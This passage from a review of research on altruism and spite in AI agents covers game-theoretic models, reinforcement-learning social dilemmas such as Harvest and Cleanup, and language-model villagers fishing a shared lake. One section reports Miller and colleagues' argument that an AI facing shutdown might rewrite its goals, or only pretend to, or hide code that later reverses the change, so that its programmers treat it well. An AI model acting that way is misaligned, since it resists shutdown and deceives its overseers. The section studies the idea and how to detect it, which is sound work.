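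To illustrate this second problem, suppose two assistants each have 10 hours of computing time. A's hours are worth 10 to its user tomorrow, or 8 if it uses them today. B can spend its hours today on something worth 10, or save them for an urgent job tomorrow worth 30. A has α = 0.5 and B is self-interested. If B spends its hours today, A will give up its own hours tomorrow for the urgent job, because half of 30 is more than 10. B therefore spends its hours today, and its user gets 40 while A's user gets 0.

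A can prevent this by using its hours today, which leaves nothing for a rescue. B then saves its own hours, and the users get 8 and 30. A's utility rises from 20 to 23, but 2 units go to waste. If A were self-interested, B would expect no rescue, and the users would get 10 and 30.

### When altruists won't punish

Altruism can also undermine cooperation when all agents are equally altruistic. In another of our illustrations, an agent can pay 1 to give its partner 2. If the partner fails to contribute, the agent can pay 1 to take 3 from it, and the partner then makes one later contribution it would otherwise have withheld.

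Contributing without any threat changes an agent's utility by 2α − 1, so it is worthwhile when α is at least 1/2. An agent that punishes loses 1 and later receives 2, a net gain of 1. The defector loses 3 from the punishment and 1 from contributing later. Punishing therefore changes the punisher's utility by 1 − 4α and is worthwhile only when α is at most 1/4.

| α of both agents | Utility from contributing unprompted | Utility from punishing a defector | What happens | Payoff to each per round |
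|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | Both contribute for fear of punishment | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | Both contribute for fear of punishment | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | Neither contributes | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.4 | Both contribute unprompted | 1 |

When their altruism is between 1/4 and 1/2, the agents care too much about others to punish them, but not enough to contribute. A designer who raised their altruism from 0 to 0.4 would therefore end the cooperation they already had.

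A milder punishment, taking 1 from the partner instead of 3, would help because agents would carry it out at any α up to 1/2, and it would still deter a partner with even slight concern for others. It would not deter a self-interested partner, which saves 1 by defecting, loses 1 to the punishment, and has to contribute later either way. Deterring that partner would require a harsher punishment, which no agent with an α of 1/2 or more would inflict.

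Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, found a similar gap in a public goods game. Each member of a group chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost of e²/2, and each unit of effort gives every member g. The members then see who contributed what and can pay to harm one another. The weight that each puts on another member's payoff depends on that member's effort:

weight = a + λ(2e − 1)

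Here a is unconditional altruism, and λ is the strength of reciprocity, the tendency to wish contributors well and shirkers ill. Hwang and Bowles apply these weights to the average payoff of the other members, so a is not the weight on each person separately. A member punishes anyone whose payoff has a negative weight. To escape punishment, a member therefore needs an effort of at least

(λ − a) / (2λ)

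The more altruistic the group, the less a member has to contribute to avoid punishment. The required contribution is half of full effort at a = 0 and falls to zero at a = λ.

We filled in the model for ten people with g = 0.3 and λ = 0.25.

| Unconditional altruism (a) | Effort of each member | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
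| 0.3 | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.38 |

When a is between −0.15 and 0.1, members do just enough to avoid punishment, so effort falls as altruism rises. At 0.1, they contribute what self-interested people would contribute without punishment. Beyond that point, altruism raises effort directly, but effort doesn't return to its level at a = 0 until a reaches two thirds. The mildly spiteful group does best in this table because the threat of punishment is enough to keep its members working. With stronger spite, members would actually punish one another, which harms both sides.

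Hwang and Bowles prove that such a range exists unless reciprocity is absent or so strong that everyone contributes fully. Stronger reciprocity widens the range. They find the same pattern in large groups that include some self-interested members.

Hwang and Bowles's result depends on their assumption that people punish because they want shirkers to suffer, whereas an agent in our two-agent illustration punishes to get a later contribution. They support this assumption with experiments, including one in which people played only once and had to give up as much as they took from the person they punished. Punishment could neither change anyone's later behaviour nor narrow the gap in earnings, yet 60% of cooperators punished defectors.

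If agents punish to change behaviour, greater altruism might make them more willing to punish, because they also care about the other people the defector would let down. Suppose the later contribution in our illustration also gave 2 to each of two bystanders. Their total gain of 4 would offset the defector's loss of 4, so punishing would be worthwhile at any α. With three bystanders, altruism would strengthen the motive to punish. Altruism is therefore most likely to weaken punishment between two agents, or when the benefits of good behaviour go mainly to the punisher.

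Some evidence suggests that altruistic people punish less. In *Strong reciprocity and team production*, Carpenter, Bowles and colleagues (2009) had 172 students play ten rounds of a public goods game in changing groups of four or eight. After each round, students could spend one unit to take two away from another student, and 89% did so at least once. The researchers measured altruism by how much a student would contribute if the others had given nothing in the previous round, and reciprocity by how closely a student's contributions followed the others'.

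Students whose altruism was one standard deviation higher spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment, while those whose reciprocity was one standard deviation higher spent 0.31 standard deviations more. The effect of altruism is small, and both measures come from the same decisions and are strongly negatively correlated, so it is hard to separate their effects with confidence.

Hwang and Bowles describe an evolutionary version of the problem. In a population of people who contribute and punish free riders, unconditional altruists do slightly better because they enjoy the same cooperation without spending resources on punishment. They gradually replace the punishers, and free riders can then exploit the altruists and take over. The altruists harm no one directly, but they undermine cooperation by displacing the punishers who protected it.

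One remedy is to reward contributors instead of punishing free riders. Hwang and Bowles say that with rewards, greater altruism could not reduce contributions. They also suggest that a population might do better if some members were altruistic and others reciprocal, but none were both, although they have not studied this case in detail. A developer with many agents could try this by having agents with a low α enforce the rules.

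### Selection for altruism and for spite

In the market at the start of this section, altruism failed because a self-interested partner had no reason to respond to it. In other games, a partner that recognises an altruist changes its behaviour, and the altruist can gain more from that change than it gives up by being generous.

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, asked which preferences would spread in such games. Agents in their approach act on whatever preferences they have, but only their payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Their game also serves as the main example for DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. Two agents choose efforts x₁ and x₂, and the first receives

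p₁ = x₁(m + κx₂ − x₁)

The second agent's payoff has the same form. The number m sets the scale of the payoffs, and κ measures how each agent's effort affects the other's productivity. Effort raises the other agent's productivity when κ is positive, as when two teams write software that works together, and lowers it when κ is negative, as when two fleets fish the same waters.

Each agent has the additive utility, p₁ + α₁p₂, and sees the other's coefficient. The first agent's best effort is then

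x₁ = (m + κ(1 + α₁)x₂) / 2

An agent with a different coefficient chooses a different effort, and its partner adjusts. Later researchers extended Bester and Güth's analysis to spite and showed that exactly one coefficient is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with any other coefficient cannot displace it:

α = κ / (2 − κ)

At κ = 0.5, this gives an altruism coefficient of 1/3. We calculated an agent's payoff against several partners, with m = 10.

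| Agent's own α | Partner with α = 0 | Partner with α = 1/3 | Partner with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 51.0 |
| 1/3 | 44.6 | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 42.9 | 45.0 | 50.0 |

Of these three, the agent with α = 1/3 earns the most against every partner. It works harder than is best for its own payoff, but this makes its partner's effort more productive, so the partner works harder too. In each mixed pair, the self-interested partner earns more than the altruist (46.5 against 44.6), but the altruist earns more than a self-interested agent would in its place, so moderate altruism can spread through a self-interested population.

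Complete altruism (α = 1) does not survive selection. In a population of complete altruists, each agent would earn 50, the most that equal efforts can produce, but a self-interested newcomer would earn 51 and a newcomer with α = 1/3 would earn 52. Selection stops at the point where the partner's response no longer makes up for what an agent loses by being more generous.

At κ = −0.5, the stable coefficient is −0.2, which is spite.

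| Agent's own α | Partner with α = 0 | Partner with α = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 15.58 |
| −0.2 | 16.07 | 15.63 |

A spiteful agent also works harder than is best for its own payoff, this time because its effort hurts its partner. The partner responds by working less, which benefits the spiteful agent. The choice between spiteful and self-interested preferences is a prisoner's dilemma here, because spite earns more against either type of partner, but two spiteful agents each get 15.63, while two self-interested agents would each get 16.

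The tragedy of the commons from an earlier section is the same game with κ = −1 and m = 1, and its stable coefficient is −1/3. Two self-interested agents receive a total of 0.222 from the resource, while two agents with the stable coefficient receive a total of 0.188. Selection thus makes agents more spiteful in a situation where people might hope altruism would help, and spite narrows the range of settlements they would accept in a later dispute.

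### Fixed actions and the cost of complexity

Spite benefits an agent in this game because its partner gives way. The partner could instead commit to an effort in advance, whatever the other agent is like. DiGiovanni and colleagues add agents that do this to the model and find that no strategy is then evolutionarily stable in the full sense. A population with the coefficient κ/(2 − κ) is still stable in a weaker sense, and so is one whose members always choose the effort that self-interested agents would choose.

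In the game with κ = 0.5, for example, altruists with α = 1/3 each choose an effort of 7.5. An agent that always chooses 7.5, regardless of its partner, earns as much as they do, so such agents can become common by chance. Once they are common, a self-interested newcomer can earn 47.3 instead of 46.9 by reducing its effort to about 6.9, because its partners don't react. The altruists had kept self-interested agents out by responding to their partners, much as the punishers kept out free riders in the population that Hwang and Bowles describe.

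Calculating a best response to every partner also takes more computation than repeating a fixed action. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in a single game, even a tiny penalty for this computation eliminates both altruism and spite, leaving the fixed action that self-interested agents would choose as the only stable strategy.

Other-regarding preferences can return if agents play many different games. An agent with fixed actions has to learn a separate action for each game, whereas an agent with a coefficient on others' payoffs can use the same coefficient in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated ten agents that divided their time between two versions of the game. When each additional fixed action carried a large enough penalty, the agents ended up with a single coefficient for both versions.

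The coefficient depended on the mixture of games. Agents that split their time equally between games with κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5 became altruistic. When they spent 70% of their time on the harmful game, their coefficient was almost exactly 0. At 90%, they did nearly as badly as in any simulation with that mixture. Rare games could also have a large effect if the stakes were high. When the two games had κ = −0.75 and κ = 0.05, agents that spent about a tenth of their time on the first became about as spiteful as agents that played it most of the time.

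DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that AI agents trained together by reinforcement learning might acquire altruism or spite in this way, because developers often penalise complicated policies and neural networks tend to favour simple ones. If so, developers who want to avoid spite should look at the few highly competitive tasks in an agent's training, even when most of its tasks are harmless. This is a conjecture, however. The researchers chose the cost of additional actions to be about the smallest that reliably produced agents with coefficients, and they admit it may look unrealistically large compared with the cost of calculating best responses.

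Complexity also matters to the more hopeful "secret handshake" argument. Suppose a few newcomers behave like everyone else towards ordinary agents but cooperate fully when they recognise one another. They lose nothing against the others and earn more among themselves, so they spread, and no population that forgoes gains from cooperation can be stable. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that this requires a more complicated strategy, and that the penalty for complexity can prevent the newcomers from becoming established. This reply may be weaker for software agents, which may be able to recognise their own kind with very little added complexity if they can compare one another's code.

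### Why preferences have to be visible

Altruism and spite raise an agent's payoff in the externality game only because its partner can see them. To check this, we let a newcomer enter a self-interested population whose members assume the newcomer is self-interested too. At κ = 0.5, a hidden altruist with α = 1/3 still works harder, but its partner doesn't respond, and it earns 44.1 instead of 44.4. In a population of altruists, a hidden egoist earns 47.3 instead of 46.9. At κ = −0.5, a hidden spiteful agent earns 15.96 instead of 16. When nobody can see anyone's preferences, selection favours self-interest in both games.

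DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore call it a substantive assumption that agents can see each other's preferences. They note that agents who meet repeatedly can, under certain conditions, learn what others value, but that agents often have reasons to send false signals.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an advanced AI might deliberately change its own preferences, without waiting for selection to change them, to get better treatment from others. In their opening example, programmers are thinking of turning off an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If the AI merely promised to look after them, it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and they would know this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than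 if they turned it off.

Miller and colleagues say that an AI will usually want to make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its new goals. An AI that was much more powerful than everyone else would not care how they treated it, so it would probably keep its old goals.

A self-interested AI in the externality game would gain by making itself altruistic at κ = 0.5 and spiteful at κ = −0.5, for the same reasons that selection favours those preferences. It could also gain in bargaining by making itself harder to satisfy. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents have to divide $100 or get nothing. If one agent would hate to accept less than $80 and the other can see this, the first will probably get $80, unless the other has made the same change to itself.

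An altruistic AI might also protect itself by becoming less altruistic. In the daily game with self-interested B, an assistant with α = 0.5 may end up helping B without getting help in return. If it visibly lowered its coefficient to 0, B would have a reason to help again, and the assistant's user and B's user would get 3 each instead of 0 and 4 respectively. The original altruist would prefer this, since it values the first outcome at 4.5 and the second at 2. Its decision to change would take B's user into account, but the resulting agent would no longer care about B's user.

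Miller and colleagues point out that an AI would usually do even better by pretending to change its goals, because its partners would treat it well while it kept acting on the old ones. It might also make the change but hide code that later reversed it. Other agents should expect this and look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as source code written so that outsiders can easily identify the AI's goals. An AI that can change its goals once can change them again, so its partners need some assurance that the new goals will last.

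Partners who can't see an agent's code can try to infer its altruism from its behaviour. But the agent may help for other reasons, such as that the work also benefits its own user. Watching how it treats a partner who would gain less from its help can distinguish the two. An agent with α = 0.5 will give up 1 unit to bring a partner 3 but not to bring a partner 1, while an agent that helps because the work benefits its own user will help both.

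Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) turned this idea into a general method in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They assume that each agent's utility is its private reward plus the average reward of the others multiplied by a fixed altruism level. They prove that an observer who sees each agent in two sufficiently different groups can infer its altruism level exactly, provided the agents play a kind of equilibrium in which better actions are more likely. With only one group, several combinations of altruism and private rewards can explain the same behaviour.

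The tests used random games with three players, drawn from a pool of four. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the best method's error in estimating altruism levels was 0.024 with data from all four possible groups and 0.352 with data from only one, although the total amount of observed behaviour was the same. A second method did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040), so extra groups do not always matter as much.

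In another test, three slightly spiteful simulated chefs worked in pairs. Observing all three pairs reduced the error in the chefs' inferred altruism levels from 0.076 to 0.008. Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred rewards to build AI partners with any chosen level of altruism towards a chef. An earlier method had inferred the chefs' rewards incorrectly. When the researchers raised the intended altruism of partners built with that method, the chefs did no better and sometimes did worse.

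These results come from small simulated worlds whose rules the observer knew. The agents also knew one another's rewards, and each was equally altruistic towards every partner, unlike an agent that is loyal to its own group or adjusts its altruism to each partner. The simulated agents also had no reason to mislead the observer. An AI would have a reason if it expected better treatment from partners who think it is altruistic, and it could then behave like an altruist in every group where it knows someone is watching.

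## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers who train their own agents can write altruism into the reward, so they don't have to infer how altruistic the agents are. The agents must still discover by trial and error how to help one another, and they may never learn to cooperate even when their reward favours it.

### Apples, rivers and rewards

The standard tests are sequential social dilemmas, in which agents move around a grid for many steps and cooperation is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single choice. In Commons Harvest, or Harvest for short, an agent gets 1 point for each apple it eats. Apples grow back faster where more of them are left, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. The agent that eats an apple gets the whole benefit, but slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for every agent. In Cleanup, which Xu and colleagues also used, apples grow only while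 agents keep a river clean, and cleaning earns no points. In some versions of both games, an agent can also fire a beam that takes away 1 of its own points and 50 of its target's.

In these experiments, an agent's payoff is the points it scores. Groups of agents that maximise only their own points often do badly. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained seven self-interested agents in Harvest. In games of 1,000 steps, the agents ate their apples at step 46 on average and scored a total of 211 points, less than a third of the score of the study's most productive group.

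Adding other agents' points to an agent's reward as they arrive can misrepresent who is better off, a problem that one-shot games don't have. An agent that has just eaten an apple seems better off than one that is cleaning, even if the cleaner will soon eat the apples that its work makes possible. Some researchers therefore use running totals or forecasts of each agent's points. The weights on those totals aren't directly comparable with α.

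### Inequity aversion, stag hunts and mixed populations

Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave agents a dislike of unequal results. With two agents, the utility is

U₁ = p₁ − a × (agent 2's lead) − b × (agent 1's lead)

where a lead counts as zero for the agent that is behind. By our algebra, an agent that is ahead acts as if it had an α of b/(1 − b), and an agent that is behind acts as if it had an α of −a/(1 + a). If a and b are both 0.5, the agent is impartial when it is ahead (α = 1) and spiteful when it is behind (α = −1/3).

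Mohamed and colleagues explain that dislike of being ahead (weighted by b) leads agents to share the cleaning in Cleanup, while dislike of being behind (weighted by a) gives them a reason to fire at agents that take more in Harvest. In our own example, A has 10 points, B has 20, a is 0.5 and b is 0, so A's utility is 5. If A fires, A has 9 points and B has −30, so A's utility rises to 9 while the total score falls from 30 to −21. Raising b above about 0.1 would stop A from firing.

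Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on a weighted sum of their own and others' rewards. According to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, they proved that this makes agents more likely to settle on the good equilibrium of a stag hunt. An altruist needs less confidence that its partner will cooperate. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and hunting stag alone yields nothing, a self-interested hunter needs a 25% chance that the other will hunt stag too, while a hunter with α = 1 needs only 12.5%. Agents that begin by acting almost at random are therefore more likely to find the stag worth hunting if they are altruistic.

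McKee and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target ratio between the other agents' average reward and its own, and reduced the agent's utility as the actual ratio moved away from the target. They expressed the target as an angle. At 0° all the reward should go to the agent, at 45° the agent's reward should equal the others' average, and at 90° all the reward should go to the others. They studied populations whose members had different targets.

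Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this preference at several angles in *SocialJax*, a collection of nine fast-running social dilemmas. In a Harvest map without walls, the agents' total reward was 80 at 0°, 68 at 45° and 255 at 90°. In Cleanup, it was 0, 51 and 1,411 at the same angles. Aiming for equality helped little in either game, probably because agents that all strip the patches, or all leave the river dirty, are already equal. At 90°, some agents left too many apples for others, which lowered the total harvest.

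### The self-interest level of a game that agents have to learn

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much concern for others a game requires, which none of these early designs did. In their 2023 paper, they had calculated the self-interest level from a table of payoffs. Harvest and Cleanup have no such table, so the researchers estimated the level by training agents with more and more reward sharing.

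Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

U₁ = s p₁ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' payoffs)

Dividing by s gives the additive form, with

α = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s)

In a group of seven, an agent that keeps half its reward has an α of only 1/6, and one that keeps one seventh has an α of 1.

Willis and colleagues first trained a single agent, then added others one at a time, all self-interested. In Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven collapsed. The researchers then lowered s in steps, training the agents for 18 million moves at each step, and repeated the whole process five times. They took the self-interest level to be the largest s at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best measured. The table shows the average totals around that point, with our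 conversions to α.

| Share kept (s) | α | Total in Harvest | Total in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated level is at least 0.29 but below 0.33 in Harvest, and at least 0.25 but below 0.29 in Cleanup. Agents therefore needed an α of about 0.4 in Harvest and 0.5 in Cleanup. The difference between the games is uncertain because it depends on the cutoff for significance. At s = 0.29 in Cleanup, the p-value was 0.06, and the researchers counted the result as worse because they had set the cutoff at 0.1. With the more usual cutoff of 0.05, both games would have had a level of at least 0.29.

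The researchers deliberately started with agents that had selfish habits. If a level of sharing overcomes those habits, it probably leaves no selfish equilibrium, which is the strict standard they also used in 2023. When they started with agents that had only played alone, groups learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. The altruism a group needs thus depends partly on what its members did before, as in a stag hunt.

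Even the cooperative groups did much worse than they could have. In Harvest, one agent alone collected more than seven cooperating agents did together. With complete sharing, all seven would have been better off if six had waited in an empty corner while the seventh harvested alone.

In one Cleanup group, an agent became a full-time cleaner and ate nothing. Willis and colleagues treat reward sharing as a contract under which agents actually pay one another. If s is 0.25 and the other six agents divide the 4,613 apples equally, the cleaner has 577 after the payments and each of the others has 673. If a designer used the same formula only as a training signal, the agents could behave identically, but the cleaner's user would get nothing and each of the other users would get 769.

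### When sharing everything works less well

Guo and colleagues compared partial reward sharing with α = 1, which gives every agent the same common reward. The table shows the total reward in six of their nine games. In Coins, two agents can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together. In Gift Refinement, a token becomes more valuable when its owner gives it away.

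| Game | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, two rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Agents needed some sharing in every game, but the amount varied widely. An α of 0.25 was enough in Coop Mining, while any reduction below 1 hurt performance in Gift Refinement. In Cleanup, agents with α = 0.5 earned almost twice as much as agents with α = 1. Partially altruistic agents also did better than agents with α = 1 in the Cleanup experiment by Xu and colleagues.

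Guo and colleagues point to two problems that could explain the loss. The first is the credit assignment problem, in which agents have trouble learning which of their own actions helped, as Xu and colleagues' agents did. The second is the lazy agent problem, in which an agent that receives everyone's points can earn a good reward while doing nothing, so it may never learn to work. Neither problem would affect agents that already knew the consequences of their actions, because such agents could not lower the total by caring about it more. The best α for training agents may therefore be lower than for agents that are already competent.

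A detail of the rules can also make common reward go wrong. Kong, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), tested common reward in a stag hunt in which each agent leaves the map after one successful hunt and no longer receives a share of what the others catch. Agents trained on the group's total reward therefore tended to put off hunting until the last few steps, and often missed the chance to catch a stag together.

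The *SocialJax* results for Harvest don't match those of Willis and colleagues, who found that α = 0.4 was enough. On the open map in *SocialJax*, agents with α = 0.5 earned only two thirds as much as agents with common reward. The two studies used different maps and different tests of what counts as enough, so the self-interest level needed seems to depend on the version of the game and how the agents are trained. Designers can't assume that a level found in one setting will work in another.

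### Fairness, forecasts and who does the cleaning

A group can have a high total reward while one agent does all the work. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (posted in July 2026, but with a 2022 conference header) combines altruism with a preference for equality to prevent this. Each agent puts a weight of 0.3 on its own reward and 0.7 on its partner's. Without the preference for equality, this would be equivalent to an additive α of 2.3. The agents' inequality aversion is 0.8 in Cleanup and 0.4 in Harvest, on the scale from an earlier section where 0 stands for the sum and 1 for the product. They apply both preferences to expected future rewards, so an agent that cleans now and eats later doesn't count as poor in the meantime.

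The researchers tested pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed, and ran each method ten times.

| Agents' objective | Total reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 |
| Common reward | 0.18 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 |
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0 |

When the researchers varied the two preferences separately, stronger altruism made the pair clean more, but rewards and work became very unequal if an agent put nearly all the weight on its partner. Stronger fairness hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but divided it more evenly. In Harvest, altruistic and fair agents earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents with a common reward and 0.49 for self-interested agents. Each figure comes from one training run, so luck may explain part of the gap.

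All the methods so far let agents read one another's rewards, which agents that belong to different companies usually can't do. Mohamed and colleagues removed this access, though their agents could still see what the others saw and did during training. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its own experience, then used the same predictor to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place.

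Benevolent agents, which valued the others' average reward, used these estimates to decide which of their own actions to reinforce. Inequity-averse agents used them to calculate their own reward, along with a forecast of what each agent was about to earn. The table shows averages over eight runs, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest.

| Agents | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
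|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and forecast | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Cleanup, the benevolent agents that saw true rewards split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards produced only 12% less than the benevolent agents, and each got about a fifth of the apples.

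The improvement seems to come from the forecast rather than from using estimates in place of true rewards. The inequity-averse agents with true rewards had no forecast, so they treated a cleaner as far behind even when apples were about to grow for it. Without the forecast, the agents that used estimates produced only about half as much, less than the agents with true rewards. The forecast is also fragile. When each agent could see only a small part of the map, the inequity-averse agents with the forecast collected nothing in Cleanup, while the benevolent agents that used estimates did as well as before.

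A third game, Escape Room, separates willingness to help from coordination. With five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 point each, before the agents waiting at the door can leave and collect 10 points each. Self-interested agents never learn to pull the lever. The best groups reached the maximum total of 17, with or without access to true rewards, but the same three agents lost a point in every game.

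Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of who had done well in past games, and reduced the value of an agent's gains if it had been ahead. In one group the total fell to 13, but even the worst-off agent now gained 1.3 per game. The total fell because the agents had learned to share the burden of pulling the lever but had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each agent pulled at the first step in about 35% of games, regardless of what the others were doing, so exactly three agents pulled at that step in only 18% of games.

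### Gifts for helpful partners

In most of these experiments, every agent in a group has the same preference. Guo and colleagues also mixed agents trained on common reward with agents trained on their own reward. On the open Harvest map, one self-interested agent was enough to ruin the others' harvest. It ate the last apples in each patch, and the cooperators tended to hold back even more when it was present. When walls divided the apples between two rooms, it took more than one such agent to do the same damage.

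Kong and colleagues designed an algorithm, LASE, to protect altruists against such partners. A LASE agent gives away part of its reward and decides each partner's share in three steps:

1. It estimates how much reward it can expect, given what everyone has just done.
2. It predicts what the partner was likely to do by simulating the partner's view of the map, and works out the reward it would have expected on average from those actions.
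3. If the partner's actual behaviour was better for it than that average, it gives a share of its reward in proportion to the difference. Otherwise it gives nothing.

The gift gives even a self-interested partner a reason to help the giver. If A gives B a fifth of its points, B does better whenever A does. Oddly, though, the formula would give nothing to a partner whose help the LASE agent predicted with certainty, because the partner's behaviour would be no better than expected.

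In Cleanup with four LASE agents, one agent did all the cleaning, ate no apples and received the largest gifts. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, the group scored 0.80 after gifts, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward. Those agents earned more reward overall, but two of the four got none.

The difference was clearer when a single LASE agent joined three self-interested learners. Its gifts led one of them to start cleaning. When an agent trained on the group's total reward took its place, that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing, although the group's total was about the same. In another test, with partners that followed fixed rules, LASE gave more to a partner that always cleaned than to one that always tried to eat. A LASE agent reduces its gifts to partners that don't help, unlike the altruistic assistants in the previous section, which help regardless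 of what their partners do.

### Depletion, attacks and conflict

Most of these researchers judge success mainly by the group's total reward, but a higher total can leave most agents worse off, in which case it doesn't resolve a costly conflict. In the Harvest experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, benevolent agents with true rewards tripled the total, but one agent got about 560 of the 657 points. The other six averaged 16 each, while self-interested agents had averaged 30 each by stripping the patches, so six of the seven users would have preferred the depletion.

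Cleanup gives better evidence that a social preference can resolve a harmful conflict. The lowest earner among the inequity-averse agents with forecasts got 252, more than the five self-interested agents got combined.

Resource depletion doesn't always come from selfishness. In Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues included a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward and used no information about the others. Total reward rose from 211 to 302, and the poorest agent got 31. Since the control didn't make agents value one another's rewards, the gain must have come from better learning.

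Willis and colleagues found a similar case in a mushroom game. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones leads the others to eat more of them too, and ends up better off itself. Self-interested agents that learned together from scratch still ate mostly red mushrooms and did badly, which makes the game look like a social dilemma. But agents that learned in gradually larger groups discovered the benefit of eating green ones without any reward sharing, and sharing didn't help them further.

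The beam attacks come closest to what most people mean by conflict. An agent loses a point each time it fires and gains nothing directly, so self-interested agents have little reason to do it. In the July 2026 experiments on Cleanup, every kind of agent fired often at first, while acting at random, but soon stopped.

The inequity-averse agents with true rewards did not stop firing at one another in Harvest. Their average total of −1,935 is possible only with such attacks, and since each hit lowers the total by 51, it implies at least 38 hits per game. The 95% interval extends more than 4,500 points either way, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the damage. Still, we would expect agents that are spiteful when they are behind to attack.

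However, spite can't explain all the attacks. When Mohamed and colleagues increased the group to nine agents, benevolent agents with true rewards also ended with a negative total, −2,268. A benevolent agent loses utility directly when it hits another, so these agents had probably learned badly, but their attacks harm the people they serve as much as spiteful attacks would.

The rulers in the Mohists' argument attacked to take something, but a hit in these games usually wins the attacker no apples. The two-room Harvest map in *SocialJax* is closer to the Mohists' case, because an agent can use its beam to drive others out of a room and keep the apples there for itself. But Guo and colleagues measure cooperation on that map by how many apples remain, so a group that shares the rooms peacefully could score the same as one whose guards keep everyone else out.

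## Experiments with language-model agents

The agents in the grid games began by acting at random and learned everything from their rewards. A language-model agent already has habits before its first game, because its developer trained it on human writing and then on examples of helpful behaviour. Researchers can study altruism in such an agent in three ways. They can tell it to be altruistic, which tests how it interprets the instruction. They can train it on other agents' rewards, which comes closest to writing an altruism coefficient (α) into its objective. Or they can observe what it does without a stated motive, although it may then cooperate out of habit, without giving any weight to what the others receive.

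*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives models a fairly exact instruction by assigning them a "social value orientation", a psychological measure of how much weight a person puts on others' welfare relative to their own. Most researchers instruct models with less exact words, such as "altruistic" or "selfish".

### Villagers who fished too little

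In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of instructing agents to be altruistic or selfish. They placed ten language-model villagers beside a lake and gave each one a starting strategy. Altruists received lines such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish villagers received lines such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Each round, every villager decided how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount and could punish another villager. The group then voted on a shared policy. The prompts did not explain how fishing affected the lake, so the villagers had to infer this from what happened.

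A run ended when the lake collapsed, when the first villager starved, or after 50 rounds. The researchers ran each of seven models ten times with a harsh lake and ten times with a rich one, where the fish grew back three times as fast.

| Model | Survival in the harsh lake | Survival in the rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Longer for altruistic groups | Often the full 50 rounds, especially for selfish groups |
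| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Longer for altruistic groups | About 30 rounds for both kinds of group |
| Smaller models | Short for both kinds of group | Often longer for selfish groups, while some altruistic groups starved |

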